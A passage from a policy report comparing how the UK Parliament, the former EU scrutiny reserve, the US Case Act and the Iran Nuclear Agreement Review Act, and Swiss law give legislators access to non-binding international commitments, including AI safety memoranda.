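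Chapman was less opposed to change than the written response suggested. She mentioned the possibility of a sifting committee and said that Parliament should say so if it wanted one, though she doubted that it did. She also acknowledged that in opposition she had made arguments like those she was now answering. Callanan, whose party had been in government during the earlier disputes, agreed with her that there was no strong case for fundamental reform. They had similar views on why ministers need freedom to act abroad. Chapman said the present system lets the government speak "with a single voice" and move quickly.

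Johnson wrote to Chapman on 24 March to follow up. Chapman (2026) replied on 11 May with some useful concessions on treaties. Officials were revising their guidance to encourage departments to contact the committee early, and ministers would give reasons whenever they refused it more time. She did not accept that the committee should normally receive an extra 21 sitting days when it asked. Her letter did not mention non-binding instruments or give a figure for their number.

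### Two AI memoranda with the United States

On 1 April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety testing. Their AI safety institutes agreed to develop shared ways of testing advanced models, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and explore exchanging staff. Because the memorandum was not a treaty, the CRaG Act did not apply and ministers had no duty to tell Parliament about it.

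Ministers told Parliament about the memorandum anyway, after adopting it, in a written statement to both Houses in April 2024. Chapman later described the same method. The Commons was in its Easter recess when ministers signed and did not return until 15 April. Three days later, the government rejected the repository that could have held the memorandum permanently.

The memorandum would be a borderline case under the criteria the Lords committee proposed in 2021. It placed no material obligations on people in the UK, had no obvious effect on human rights and did not depend on a treaty. Its staff exchanges and joint test need not cost much. The committee could have asked for it only on the ground that it was politically important. That was a reasonable view, since it was the first agreement of its kind between the two countries, but ministers could have disputed it. Criteria for AI texts would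 work better if they named the subject, for instance by covering any commitment to test frontier models or share the results.

A committee that had seen the draft could have asked whether AISI would share a developer's confidential information with the American institute, and whether the developer would have to consent. It might also have asked what the two institutes would do if they disagreed about a dangerous model. The Lords committee knows about agreements, but the Commons science committee might have been better placed to ask these questions. The non-binding form left the governments free to adjust their cooperation when both institutes changed their names in 2025.

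The Technology Prosperity Deal was much broader, covering AI, civil nuclear energy and quantum technology. It includes closer cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, and Donald Trump signed it on 18 September 2025 during Trump's state visit. It too is a non-binding memorandum, so the CRaG Act gave Parliament no vote on it and no period to examine it.

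The deal would easily have met the committee's 2021 criterion of political or economic importance. It would also belong on the registry the committee had proposed a week before the signing. Under the government's reply of December 2025, ministers would presumably have to treat it as significant and provide information about it, although they could do this after signing. Chapman's argument that such texts only state existing policy would be hard to apply to the whole deal, because the two leaders presented it as a major new partnership, even though parts of it, including the cooperation between the institutes, continued earlier work.

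Even if the deal had been a treaty, Parliament would normally have had only the standard 21 sitting days to scrutinise it after signature. Goldsmith pointed out that the longer scrutiny arrangements cover only treaties that the government formally classifies as free trade agreements, which leaves out smaller deals on digital trade, technology or critical minerals.

Ministers sometimes tell Parliament about ongoing talks with the United States. On 13 October 2025, they reported on negotiations for a separate UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal (Hansard, 2025). Officials had met in London, in Washington and online during August and September, and discussed digital matters, technology and tariffs. The statement summarised these subjects but did not provide a draft. A similar statement about the Technology Prosperity Deal in early September would have alerted members to the AI provisions without revealing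 either side's negotiating position.

Depositing the draft would have been harder. The American side would have had to agree to this, and negotiators working towards a state visit may not settle the wording until the last moment. The Commons had also risen on 16 September, two days before the signing, and did not sit again until 13 October. To see the text in time, a committee would have had to receive it in confidence and be ready to meet during the recess.

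## Drafts deposited before ministers agreed: the EU scrutiny reserve

While Britain was a member of the European Union, ministers gave Parliament drafts of EU documents before agreeing to them with other governments. The arrangements began in 1973, covered around 1,000 documents a year, and ended when Britain left on 31 January 2020. No arrangement since then has come as close to giving Parliament texts before ministers agree to them.

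Most decisions passed through the Council, where ministers from the member states negotiate and vote on proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A committee in each House examined the documents first. The House of Lords European Union Committee aimed to "influence the Government's position in negotiations" and hold ministers to account, according to its report *Codecision and national parliamentary scrutiny* (2009).

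The committees' leverage came from the scrutiny reserve, which each House set by its own resolution. A minister who agreed to a text before a committee had finished scrutinising it therefore had to answer to Parliament, but not to a court.

### From deposit to clearance

The House of Commons European Scrutiny Committee's *Reforming the European Scrutiny System in the House of Commons* (2013) describes the procedure, which had five steps:

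1. The government deposited a document in both Houses within two days of the Council's secretariat circulating it.
2. Within ten working days of the deposit, the responsible department sent an explanatory memorandum, signed off by a minister, on what the document would do and what the government thought of it.
3. The committees sifted the documents. The Commons committee looked at a summary of every one and decided which were legally or politically important. In the Lords, the committee's chair did the first sift and sent the more significant documents to a sub-committee.
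4. Each committee either cleared a document or kept it under scrutiny while it asked the minister for more information. It could also recommend a debate.
5. Ministers were free to agree in the Council once both committees had cleared the document and any recommended debate had taken place.

The Commons committee often considered a document within a week of receiving the memorandum, so a simple document could clear in under four weeks. This took a lot of staff. The committee had the largest support team of any Commons select committee, including two legal advisers, and departments had to write a memorandum for almost every document. Some memoranda arrived late or incomplete. The House of Lords European Union Committee's *Report on 2016-17* records that officials once copied a memorandum on food waste from a 2013 document without updating it.

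Ministers could agree to a text before scrutiny had finished if a committee gave permission, or if they considered the text confidential, routine or trivial, or much the same as one already cleared. They could also agree early if they decided there were "special reasons", but then had to explain those reasons to the committee at the first opportunity. The resolutions did not require an explanation from a minister who judged a text confidential. If Parliament copied that exception for AI commitments, ministers could use it for almost any draft they had negotiated in private.

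### Which texts the reserve covered

The two Houses wrote different rules, and the difference matters for texts without legal force. The Commons resolution, printed in Hansard (1998), applied to proposals for European legislation and to certain instruments on foreign policy, policing and justice. It also covered agreement to "a programme, plan or recommendation" for legislation. Margaret Beckett, then leader of the House, told members that the reserve would extend to pre-legislative documents.

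The Commons rules on deposit were broader, requiring ministers to deposit any document published for submission to the Council, even if it proposed no law. A general policy paper from the Commission would therefore reach the committee, but the resolution did not clearly stop a minister from endorsing the paper before the committee had finished scrutinising it. The committee complained in 2013 that the definitions predated the EU's Lisbon Treaty and that talks with the government on new wording had stalled.

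The Lords resolution of 2010 closed most of this gap. It applied to "any document" under the committee's scrutiny, and the committee's terms of reference included documents that one EU institution had sent to another and that either had made public. These terms covered non-binding policy papers. The House of Lords European Union Committee reprinted the resolution and the terms of reference in its report on 2016–17.

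Both Houses counted political agreement, in which ministers settle the substance of a text before formally adopting it, as agreement. Otherwise, a minister could have settled the text first and waited for clearance only before formal adoption. The Lords resolution also named a "general approach", the Council's informal preliminary position. Where a decision needed unanimity, both Houses treated abstention as agreement, because abstaining would let the measure through. A rule on AI commitments would need similar wording, because a minister can tell a company or another government that a text is acceptable weeks before signing it.

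### How often ministers went ahead early

From 2006–07 to 2012–13, the Commons committee examined 915 to 1,138 documents a year and judged 45% to 57% of them important enough to report on in detail. Smaller committees of members held 32 to 42 debates a year on these documents, and the full House held one to 12. The Lords committee was more selective. In 2016–17 its chair sifted 763 memoranda and sent 18% for closer examination, down from 29% the session before, partly because the committee concentrated on the most significant proposals after the Brexit referendum.

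When ministers agreed to a text before scrutiny had finished, Parliament called it an override. The totals below are based on the half-yearly figures the Lords committee published for its own reserve.

| Year | Overrides of the Lords reserve | Foreign Office overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 74 | 66 |
| 2012 | 65 | 48 |
| 2013 | 43 | 38 |
| 2014 | 68 | 53 |
| 2015 | 104 | 88 |
| 2016 | 61 | 51 |

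The Foreign Office was responsible for more than four-fifths of the overrides. Many of these concerned sanctions and other urgent foreign policy measures, and the committee accepted that they could be "difficult or impossible to avoid" when events moved quickly. Sanctions also work less well if their targets know about them in advance.

Government figures count overrides in either House. Parallel Parliament's *EU Action* (2015) reports 90 overrides and 368 memoranda from departments in the first half of 2015. *EU Action* (2017) reports 33 overrides and 557 memoranda in the second half of 2016. *EU Action* (2020) reports 54 overrides, 40 of them on foreign policy, and 348 memoranda in the last seven months of EU membership. An override could concern a document from an earlier period, so these figures do not give an exact rate, but ministers seem to have waited for scrutiny to finish in most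 cases.

Elections worsened the problem because the committees stopped work. After the 2017 election, the Commons committee did not resume examining documents until 13 November. In the second half of that year, ministers agreed to 66 foreign policy and sanctions measures before scrutiny was complete, as another answer in Parallel Parliament's *EU Action* shows.

Other overrides were harder to excuse. In February 2017 a business minister said she had agreed early to a regulation on enforcing consumer protection law because of "rapid progress" in the Council. The Lords committee wrote that this "was not how we expect Government to behave" and invited her to explain herself in person. It dropped the invitation after she apologised and her department promised safeguards against a repeat. In another case, peers had allowed ministers to agree to a tax avoidance directive at a meeting on 25 May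 2016. The Council agreed only on 17 June, and the government did not wait for clearance or ask for permission again.

Override figures also miss documents that ministers never deposited. In 2016, a Lords sub-committee was expecting a draft measure on mobile roaming charges. The department asked for clearance without depositing the text, then failed to answer the sub-committee's questions.

### Two policy papers without legal force

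The Commons committee's 2013 report describes the scrutiny of one non-binding document, the Commission's 2012 blueprint for closer economic and monetary union. The blueprint was a communication, a type of policy paper with no legal force. In it, the Commission argued that only the European Parliament could give EU decisions democratic legitimacy, and in January 2013 the Commons committee recommended that the whole House debate it.

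The committee could recommend such a debate, but only the government could schedule one. The debate did not take place until 18 June, after the committee had pressed hard for it and written to the prime minister. Members then passed a resolution that contradicted the blueprint by describing national parliaments as the foundation of democratic legitimacy in the EU.

This probably did not change government policy. David Cameron, the prime minister, had already called national parliaments the true source of democratic legitimacy in a speech on 23 January. The debate recorded the House's opinion five months after the committee had asked for it, by which time a minister signing an AI commitment would usually have moved on to other business. Members also received the blueprint as a finished Commission paper, so they could hope to influence how ministers responded to it, but not its wording.

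The Lords committee chose a simpler method for the Commission's 2017 work programme, which set out the proposals the Commission intended to make. After the Commission published it in October 2016, each sub-committee looked at the parts within its remit, and the main committee sent the Commission a single letter on 1 February 2017. The letter welcomed the overall approach and asked for national parliaments to have a chance to comment on such programmes. The process did not depend on the government finding time for a debate, but it still took over three months.

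In at least one other case the process failed altogether. In June 2017 heads of government endorsed 27 measures on countries' national reform programmes, which set out their economic policies. The measures appear to have been the EU's annual economic recommendations, which are not legally binding. Neither committee had an opportunity to clear them before they were endorsed, according to the written answer in Parallel Parliament's *EU Action*. The general election had just taken place, and the Lords committee did not start considering documents again until 27 June.

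### Whether the scrutiny was "real"

Lord Kerr, who served on the Lords committee and four of its sub-committees, told peers in March 2026 that the committees' scrutiny, "unlike today's, was real" (Parallel Parliament, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate*, 2026). He was comparing it with the treatment of treaties since Brexit. He said the committees could, and did, summon ministers to answer questions before the ministers voted in the Council.

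Some of the evidence supports him. In January 2017 a Lords sub-committee questioned a minister, George Eustice, about a draft regulation limiting cadmium in fertilisers while the text was still under scrutiny. The government wanted a higher limit than the Commission had proposed, and the committee's report on the session complained that ministers had still failed to explain why.

In other cases the questions came too late. The government overrode the Commons reserve to support a general approach on tobacco products, and the House of Commons European Scrutiny Committee took evidence from the minister only afterwards. The committee's *Meeting Summary 06 November 2013* (2013) records that it then recommended a debate.

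Witnesses to the Commons inquiry of 2012–13 gave a mixed account of how much the system achieved. Katrin Auel, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, ranked the Commons highly among European parliaments for analysing documents, holding ministers to account afterwards and working in the open, but "somewhere in the middle" for influencing the government's position. Richard Bacon, a former member of the committee, said sifting seemed to be "there for its own sake" and that he could not see what effect it had outside Parliament.

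Chris Bryant thought Parliament could influence the government by engaging early, because this made ministers and officials think the issues through before meetings. That effect would be valuable but would leave little evidence, which may partly explain why participants in the scrutiny system disagreed about its worth.

A government that listened to its parliament could still be outvoted in the Council, and Julie Smith of Cambridge University pointed out that this "is the end of the story", however good the scrutiny was. Negotiators could also change a text after a committee had examined it. Between 2009 and 2013 the Council and the European Parliament agreed 81% of legislation at first reading, up from 33% between 1999 and 2004. They usually reached these deals in closed talks with the Commission. Late in the talks, negotiators could add major provisions, such as limits on bankers' bonuses,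 that no national parliament had examined.

Kerr's claim therefore convincingly describes the access committees had. They received texts and the government's view of them in time to ask questions, and could make a minister explain an early decision. It is much less clear whether their questions often changed what ministers agreed to. Bacon's criticism and Kerr's praise also concern different committees. The Lords examined far fewer documents in depth, which is why Smith thought the two Houses complemented each other.

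### Why an AI memorandum would be harder to deposit

EU drafts were already circulating among more than two dozen governments when Parliament received them, and the Commission had published many of them, so depositing one revealed little that negotiators on the other side did not know. But a memorandum between the government and a single AI company is normally private until both have signed it. Giving a committee the draft could reveal what the company is offering or expose its plans to a competitor.

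The Council's secretariat also provided a clear starting point, because the two days for deposit ran from when it circulated a document. No outside body circulates a draft memorandum with OpenAI or Anthropic, so Parliament and the government would have to agree when a draft was firm enough to deposit, and members would depend on officials to recognise when a draft had reached that stage.

Under the EU scrutiny system, ministers did not deposit "non-papers", the documents most like an unsigned memorandum, which governments and EU institutions used to suggest ideas informally during negotiations. David Lidington, then minister for Europe, offered to brief the Commons committee on them orally. The committee replied that it had too many documents for regular briefings and asked for letters summarising the papers, in confidence if necessary. Simon Hix of the London School of Economics understood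 why ministers wanted to keep such papers private, but told the committee that sensitivity was "not a good enough reason".

Auel told the inquiry that Britain's parliament was among the few without regular access to the Council's restricted documents. Germany's lower house even received the coordinated instructions for the country's representative on the committee that prepares Council decisions. Governments can evidently share negotiating papers with legislators while talks continue, but the German example does not show that a private company would accept the same arrangement. A draft AI summit declaration might be easier to share than a company memorandum because many governments already have it, but a host trying to keep all of their support may still object to a committee publishing it.

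AI memoranda would be easier to handle than EU drafts in two respects. A committee would receive a handful each year instead of about 1,000, so it could examine each one properly without a large staff. The government also cannot be outvoted when it negotiates with one company, so ministers could refuse to sign until the company agreed to change a clause that the committee had persuaded them was unwise.

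## The United States: reporting to Congress after signature, and the Iran deal reviewed before it took effect

Congress has no general equivalent of the scrutiny reserve. Since 2023, however, American law has provided it with the texts of significant non-binding instruments after adoption, and a public record of them. This is most of what the House of Lords International Agreements Committee has asked British ministers for. On Iran's nuclear programme, a 2015 law also gives Congress time to review a deal, binding or not, before the president can relax sanctions.

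### Why Congress extended the Case Act

Congress passed the original Case Act in response to secret military commitments. A congressional subcommittee created in 1969 had discovered military aid and base agreements that the executive had made without Congress's knowledge, according to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. From 1972, the act required the secretary of state to send Congress, within 60 days of entry into force, every binding agreement that did not go to the Senate as a treaty.

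Reporting to Congress after signature covered most of the country's binding agreements. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so presidents usually make "executive agreements" without that vote. Bradley (2024), in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989.

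The State Department often reported agreements late. Congress demanded annual explanations and, in five separate years, barred spending on agreements reported late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* (2023). Bradley and two other law professors examined the reports from 1989 to 2017 and found that they were still late and incomplete. They also noted that the executive read the Case Act as excluding non-binding texts. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, credits their research with leading Congress to act. It also describes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as probably the most prominent case of a president using a non-binding text to get around the Act.

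The Congressional Record's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022) reprints the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's explanation that presidents had moved from treaties to executive agreements and then to non-binding instruments, which no general law required them to disclose. Members could ask for a text, but the executive had sometimes refused to provide even the final version of an instrument it had signed with a foreign government. Congress could also pass a law about a single deal, as it did with Iran, but the committee thought this took too much time to be a general solution.

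The committee's Democratic chairman and its senior Republican proposed the change together, and Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. It took effect on 19 September 2023. British ministers had rejected a similar request from the Lords committee in February 2022.

### The two-part test

The State Department has to report a non-binding instrument only if it is a "qualifying" one. The instrument must be with "foreign governments, international organizations, or foreign entities, including non-state actors". In addition, either the instrument could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or a senior member of Congress has written to the secretary of state about it.

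The State Department's regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), list seven factors that may make the impact significant. Officials consider whether, and how far, the instrument:

1. matters to relations with another country, for example because it starts a significant new policy instead of continuing existing cooperation;
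2. affects the rights or responsibilities of Americans or of people in the United States;
3. affects the laws of individual states;
4. has a budgetary impact;
5. requires changes to American law;
6. presents a new commitment or risk for the whole nation;
7. is of interest to Congress or the public.

No factor is decisive, and officials weigh them in context. The Senate committee had wanted a lower threshold. It thought any one factor should count in favour of reporting, and it urged the executive to "err on the side of inclusion" in close cases. Congressional interest is one of the factors, so members can make a text more likely to qualify by asking about it in public.

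Under an exception in the regulations, officials will usually not report a text from the regular work of the United Nations, the G20 or similar groupings if it becomes public within 30 days. This might cover an AI summit declaration that governments publish on the day they adopt it, though the AI summits are a looser series of meetings than the examples given. Congress would lose little, because it could still read the declaration, but it would not receive the accompanying statement of the president's legal authority.

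If Congress requests a non-binding instrument by letter, the instrument's significance no longer has to be argued. The letter must come from the chair or the ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party) of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee, so the minority can make a request without the majority's consent. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate committee intended a single letter to be able to cover several instruments without naming any of them. A ranking member could presumably request every non-binding instrument on frontier AI in one letter, although it is unclear whether the State Department would accept such a broad request.

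Neither route covers instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The executive urged Congress to include this exemption, and the Senate committee accepted it because the bill would not otherwise have become law. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reports that some legal scholars think the exemption may exclude many texts. It could apply to an understanding between intelligence agencies on how to test AI models for hacking abilities. The armed services and intelligence committees can ask about exempt texts, but the Case Act does not require anyone to send them.

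### When Congress receives the text

Any department that concludes a qualifying instrument must give the State Department the text and a description of its legal authority within 15 days. Each month, the State Department sends congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the instruments finalised in the previous month. It must say which laws or constitutional powers authorised each one, and whether carrying it out will need new laws or regulations. Within 120 days of an instrument taking effect, the State Department must publish the text and this legal information on its website. Classified texts and some others, including certain military and foreign aid arrangements, are exempt from publication.

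Under the monthly timetable, Congress can receive a report up to two months after signature, even if everyone meets the deadlines. For example, the State Department could report a memorandum signed on 1 July as late as 31 August.

The law does not give Congress a right to see drafts. Its definition of a qualifying instrument includes one that "is or will be under negotiation", but the duty to report covers only texts that have been "signed, concluded, or otherwise finalized", and the regulations state that it does not apply during negotiations. A committee chair could bring a draft within the definition by writing to the secretary of state about it, but could not compel anyone to hand it over before signature.

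The reference to negotiation may still have some practical value. The regulations encourage departments to identify qualifying instruments as early as possible, so officials could know months before signature that a text will go to Congress. In its report, the Senate committee called the Case Act only "a starting point" and said that departments should engage with the committee well before signing. But the report is not law, and the regulations do not instruct officials to share the drafts they identify.

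Reporting a binding agreement soon after signature can give Congress time to restrict it or refuse to fund it, because the agreement may not enter into force for months. The law provides for a second report when a binding agreement enters into force or a non-binding instrument takes effect. But many non-binding instruments take effect as soon as the parties sign them, so Congress learns of the commitment after the government has begun to carry it out.

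### El Salvador and the ranking member's letter

In March 2025 the United States arranged for El Salvador to detain people it had removed from American territory. The secretary of state announced the arrangements but did not publish the texts. In April the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote to ask for them, invoking the Case Act. The secretary then included the diplomatic notes between the two governments in the administration's report for May, according to the Congressional Research Service.

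The State Department might have reported the notes without being asked, since they concerned a new and controversial policy, but the letter removed any doubt that it had to. Within weeks, a single opposition member's request produced a text that the executive had not volunteered. No British committee chair has comparable power over a memorandum with OpenAI or another government. Still, El Salvador was already holding people under the terms by the time senators could read them.

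### Late reports and a blanket legal statement

GAO examined the first 18 months of reporting, from October 2023 to March 2025, when the State Department sent Congress 311 binding agreements and qualifying instruments. Of these, 90 were late at one or both stages, missing an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after it was concluded on 4 November 2024.

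The department did somewhat better with non-binding texts than with binding agreements. It was late with 25% of the texts and 30% of the agreements. GAO estimated from a sample that the department had published all the non-binding texts it was supposed to, 78% of them on time. For agreements, the figures were 77% published and 38% on time. However, the department spread the information over four web pages, with no way to search across them by country, agency or subject. Someone looking for every text on AI would have to open the files month by month.

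These figures include only the instruments the State Department knew about. At the end of each month it asks other departments for qualifying instruments but tells them to reply only if they have one. An official who did not realise that a technical memorandum qualified would not reply, and nobody would notice. GAO recommended that departments confirm each month that they have nothing more to report. It also found that, as of May 2026, the State Department had not set up the channel that the law requires for its staff to report breaches. The State Department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations.

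The legal information is even less useful. GAO found that the State Department did not ask other departments what authority they had relied on for a non-binding instrument, although its regulations require them to report it. It attached the same paragraph to its reports, citing the president's power under Article II of the Constitution to conduct diplomacy. According to the Congressional Research Service, every statement the department published for these instruments up to July 2026 cited only Article II. The department also used one standard sentence to say that it expected no new laws or regulations to be necessary.

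The paragraph may well be correct, because a president probably has the power to make political promises to foreign governments without a statute, and at least one appeals court has extended that power to non-binding commitments to foreign companies. But Congress asked for a detailed description so that members could see the legal authority for each commitment. If an AI memorandum depended on the Commerce Department's powers to test models, members who disliked it could consider changing those powers. They cannot learn whether it does from a paragraph that is identical for a memorandum on AI testing and an arrangement to detain deportees.

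The courts may improve compliance. The publisher of Lawfare has sued the State Department for publishing some texts late and others not at all, and on 31 August 2026 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The judge accepted that being denied information that must by law be public is an injury for which a plaintiff can sue. The case concerns only publication, and a victory would not give Congress any text sooner than the law provides. But it does show that a statutory duty can be the basis for a lawsuit, unlike a ministerial promise of "appropriate and timely information".

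The American system is also relevant to the British government's claim in 2024 that a repository would be impractical. Congress authorised $1 million a year for five years to carry out the new rules, and the State Department compiled its lists despite the failings GAO found. The department has had the most difficulty getting other departments to hand over their texts, and a British registry would probably have the same problem.

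### Three AI texts under the test

The State Department has reported at least one non-binding text on AI. The Congressional Research Service lists a multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy" among the qualifying instruments for which the department cited Article II. The other participants were foreign governments, so the text met the first part of the test.

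The defence exemption depends on whose authority the government used to conclude or carry out a text, whatever its subject, so a text about military AI is not automatically exempt. The department presumably reported this one because it relied on the president's diplomatic powers. If the Defense Department had concluded a similar text under its own powers, Congress might have received nothing under the Case Act.

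A memorandum with a foreign AI safety institute is a closer case. The American and British institutes agreed one on 1 April 2024. It passes the first part because the regulations expressly cover instruments between American and foreign government agencies. Under the second part, it was a new initiative with an important ally, on a subject that interested Congress and the public. Against that, it was technical, cost little and required no change in the law. The regulations allow a technical text to qualify if it is particularly important to relations with another country.

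The Senate committee's advice on close cases would favour reporting the memorandum. The Commerce Department, to which the American institute belonged, would have made the first assessment, and it is unclear whether it considered the memorandum significant. If it did, Congress should have received the text by the end of May 2024 and the public by about the end of July. British ministers had told both Houses of Parliament about the memorandum in April. If the Commerce Department did not report it, the chair or ranking member of either foreign affairs committee could still make it a qualifying instrument by sending a letter.

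The White House accord of September 2026 almost certainly falls outside the Act. Trump signed it with six American companies, and no foreign government, international organisation or foreign entity was a party. The Act does mention "non-state actors", but the full phrase is "foreign entities, including non-state actors", which most naturally covers only non-state actors that are foreign. This conclusion is an inference from the statute's wording, since no known court decision or official ruling deals with the accord. A letter from a ranking member would not change it, because such a letter can satisfy only the second part of the test. The same reasoning would exclude the testing agreements that the US AI Safety Institute made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

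| AI text | Is there a foreign party? | Is it significant for foreign policy? | Result under the Case Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political understanding on military AI | Yes | Apparently, as no letter from Congress is known | Reported |
| Memorandum between the American and British AI safety institutes | Yes | Arguable | Unclear whether anyone reported it |
| White House accord with six companies | No | The question does not arise | Probably outside the Act |

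The foreign-party rule makes sense in a law about foreign relations, but it produces odd results for AI. A similar US accord with Cohere, a Canadian company, could qualify if it was significant enough, but one with OpenAI could not, even if OpenAI's models posed the greater risk. If Britain adopted the American definition, the government's memoranda with OpenAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Cohere would meet the foreign-party requirement because all four companies are foreign to Britain, although ministers could still dispute whether the memoranda mattered to foreign policy. Google DeepMind, based in London but owned by an American company, would be harder to classify.

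The Act requires officials to put binding oral agreements into writing so that they can report them, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act has no similar express requirement for non-binding ones. If two leaders agreed by telephone to warn each other about dangerous AI models, there might be no text to send to Congress.

### The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act

The Case Act is designed to inform Congress. As the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, put it, "transparency is not the same as consent". Congress had demanded more than information in 2015, while Barack Obama's administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The resulting deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was non-binding, and Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. Before the negotiators finished, Congress passed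 the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, with 98 votes in the Senate and 400 in the House, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *اتفاق إيران في مرمى «الكونغرس»*.

The Act set up the following procedure:

1. Within five days of reaching a nuclear agreement with Iran, the president sends it to Congress. The administration also certifies that the agreement meets certain objectives.
2. Congress normally has 30 days to review it.
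3. During the review, the president may not relax the sanctions that the Act covers.
4. Congress can pass a joint resolution disapproving of the agreement. The president can veto the resolution, and it then takes two-thirds of both chambers to override him.
5. If Congress does nothing, the agreement goes ahead.

The president and Iran can therefore adopt the text before Congress sees it. The Act does not give members a draft, so it offers less in that respect than the EU scrutiny reserve did. Its strength is that it separates adopting the deal from carrying it out. Congress delayed the part of the deal that Iran most wanted, which created the kind of pause that ratification gives a treaty.

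The delay works because sanctions relief is an identifiable act that a law can prohibit for a fixed time. Much of what governments promise in AI memoranda involves no such act. Two institutes that agree to exchange ideas on testing can start immediately, and it would be hard to specify what they should hold back. A provision that commits money or gives a company access to public data would be easier to suspend while a committee examined it.

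Obama's administration followed the procedure. Katzman and Kerr (2015) record in *Iran Nuclear Agreement* that negotiators finalised the deal on 14 July 2015 and the administration sent Congress more than 150 pages on 19 July. The deal went ahead even though Republicans proposed a resolution of disapproval. Several Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, also opposed the deal, but Senate Democrats used a filibuster to stop the resolution from coming to a final vote, according to Semafor's *Republicans and Democrats unite*.

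Under the Act, members of Congress had the full text of the Iran deal and a fixed period to study it, and each had to take a public position before sanctions relief began. Neither House of Parliament has had that chance with a British AI memorandum. Critics could fairly say, however, that the Act let a president proceed with a major agreement that could not have won the two-thirds majority a treaty needs.

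### Whether Trump applied the Act in June 2026

On 3 June 2026, while the United States was negotiating an end to its war with Iran, Secretary of State Marco Rubio assured a House committee that the administration would comply with the Act once it had a deal. Rubio had been one of the Act's leading supporters as a senator. Trump announced a memorandum of understanding on 14 June. Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) reports that senators from both parties called for a review the next day. On 16 June, Trump told reporters that he liked the idea of sending a deal to Congress.

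Congress did not have the text at that point. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, told Semafor he had neither seen the memorandum nor received a briefing, and had asked for both. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), dated 17 June, noted that the American and Iranian accounts of the memorandum's contents differed. Trump and Iran's president signed the memorandum that day. The White House gave Congress a copy on 18 June, according to The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026), which relied on Reuters. This was within five days of the announcement, so the administration met the Act's first deadline.

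The administration did not observe the freeze on sanctions relief. On 22 June, four days after Congress received the text, the Treasury Department licensed trade in Iranian oil until 21 August. FDD's *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise and May Be Inconsistent With* (2026), from a policy institute that opposed the licence, pointed out that the Act prohibits such relief for 30 days after the president submits a nuclear agreement. Counting from 18 June, the freeze would have lasted until 18 July. According to Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law on Reporting Iran* (2026), by 1 July the administration had also not met the Act's requirements on certification, reporting and additional documents.

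Whether this broke the law depends on whether the memorandum was a nuclear agreement. It opened at least 60 days of talks on a final deal. Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026) reported that, before the signing, Republican leaders were moving towards the view that such a framework fell outside the Act. Josh Hawley called it "a template for further negotiations", and John Kennedy wanted Congress to vote only on a final agreement. The National Law Review's *US–Iran Sanctions Update* likewise discussed the Act as possibly applying to a later nuclear deal.

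Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator who had helped to draft the Act, told Jewish Insider that a ceasefire and a promise to discuss the nuclear programme might not have to go to Congress, but that an agreement on any element of the programme might. The memorandum did contain such an agreement. Both sides undertook to maintain the status quo, which included leaving Iran's nuclear programme as it was, until they reached a final deal, according to Mondaq's *New Iran Authorization Implements Memorandum Of Understanding*. The United States promised oil waivers in the same text.

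Under Kaine's test, the case for applying the Act looks stronger than the case against. The administration's supporters could reply that a promise to change nothing during talks is only a condition for holding the talks. The Algemeiner's *Conservative Lawmakers, Analysts Suggest Controversial US-Iran Deal Might Be Nixed by Congress* reported that legal scholars disagreed, and that some argued an interim political understanding might fall outside the Act.

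Congress was unlikely to settle the argument with a vote. Kaine doubted that opponents could find the 60 Senate votes needed for a resolution of disapproval, and Trump could have vetoed it. A former senior House aide told Asharq Al-Awsat that only the majority or minority leader in either chamber can introduce such a resolution. There is no known record of either chamber voting on one. The administration gave Congress the text in time but did not apply the rest of the Act to the memorandum.

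The State Department treated the memorandum as a qualifying non-binding instrument under the Case Act and cited the president's Article II authority for it. The administration's supporters could dispute whether an interim text was a nuclear agreement, but that did not matter under the Case Act, which used a broader test of significance. The Case Act was also easier to apply and required much less of the president.

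The Act allows five days for sending the text to Congress and 30 for reviewing it, which could delay sanctions relief by about 35 days. Bridgeman argued in *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026) that Congress should repeal the Act, because the alternatives were to prolong a disastrous war or to ignore the law. This is a serious objection to any fixed waiting period, although few AI commitments would be as urgent as a ceasefire.

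The memorandum also made a conflict with the Act hard to avoid, because it committed the United States to issue the oil waivers immediately upon signing, while the Act, if it applied, prohibited them for 30 days. Members who had seen the draft before Trump signed it could have pointed this out while negotiators could still move the date, or Congress could have passed an exception. The United States withdrew the relief in early July, more than a week before the 30 days would have ended. Chouiref and Mehdiyev (2026) reported in *Иран осудил США за «вопиющее» нарушение Исламабадского меморандума* that Iran called the withdrawal a flagrant violation of the memorandum.

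## Switzerland and the migration compact: consulting parliament on a non-binding text

Swiss law comes closer to prior deposit than British or American law does. The government must consult parliamentary committees on important foreign policy plans, which can include texts without legal force. In 2018, however, the government consulted them on the UN's Global Compact for Migration only after announcing that it would approve the text. Parliament then took six years to settle its position.

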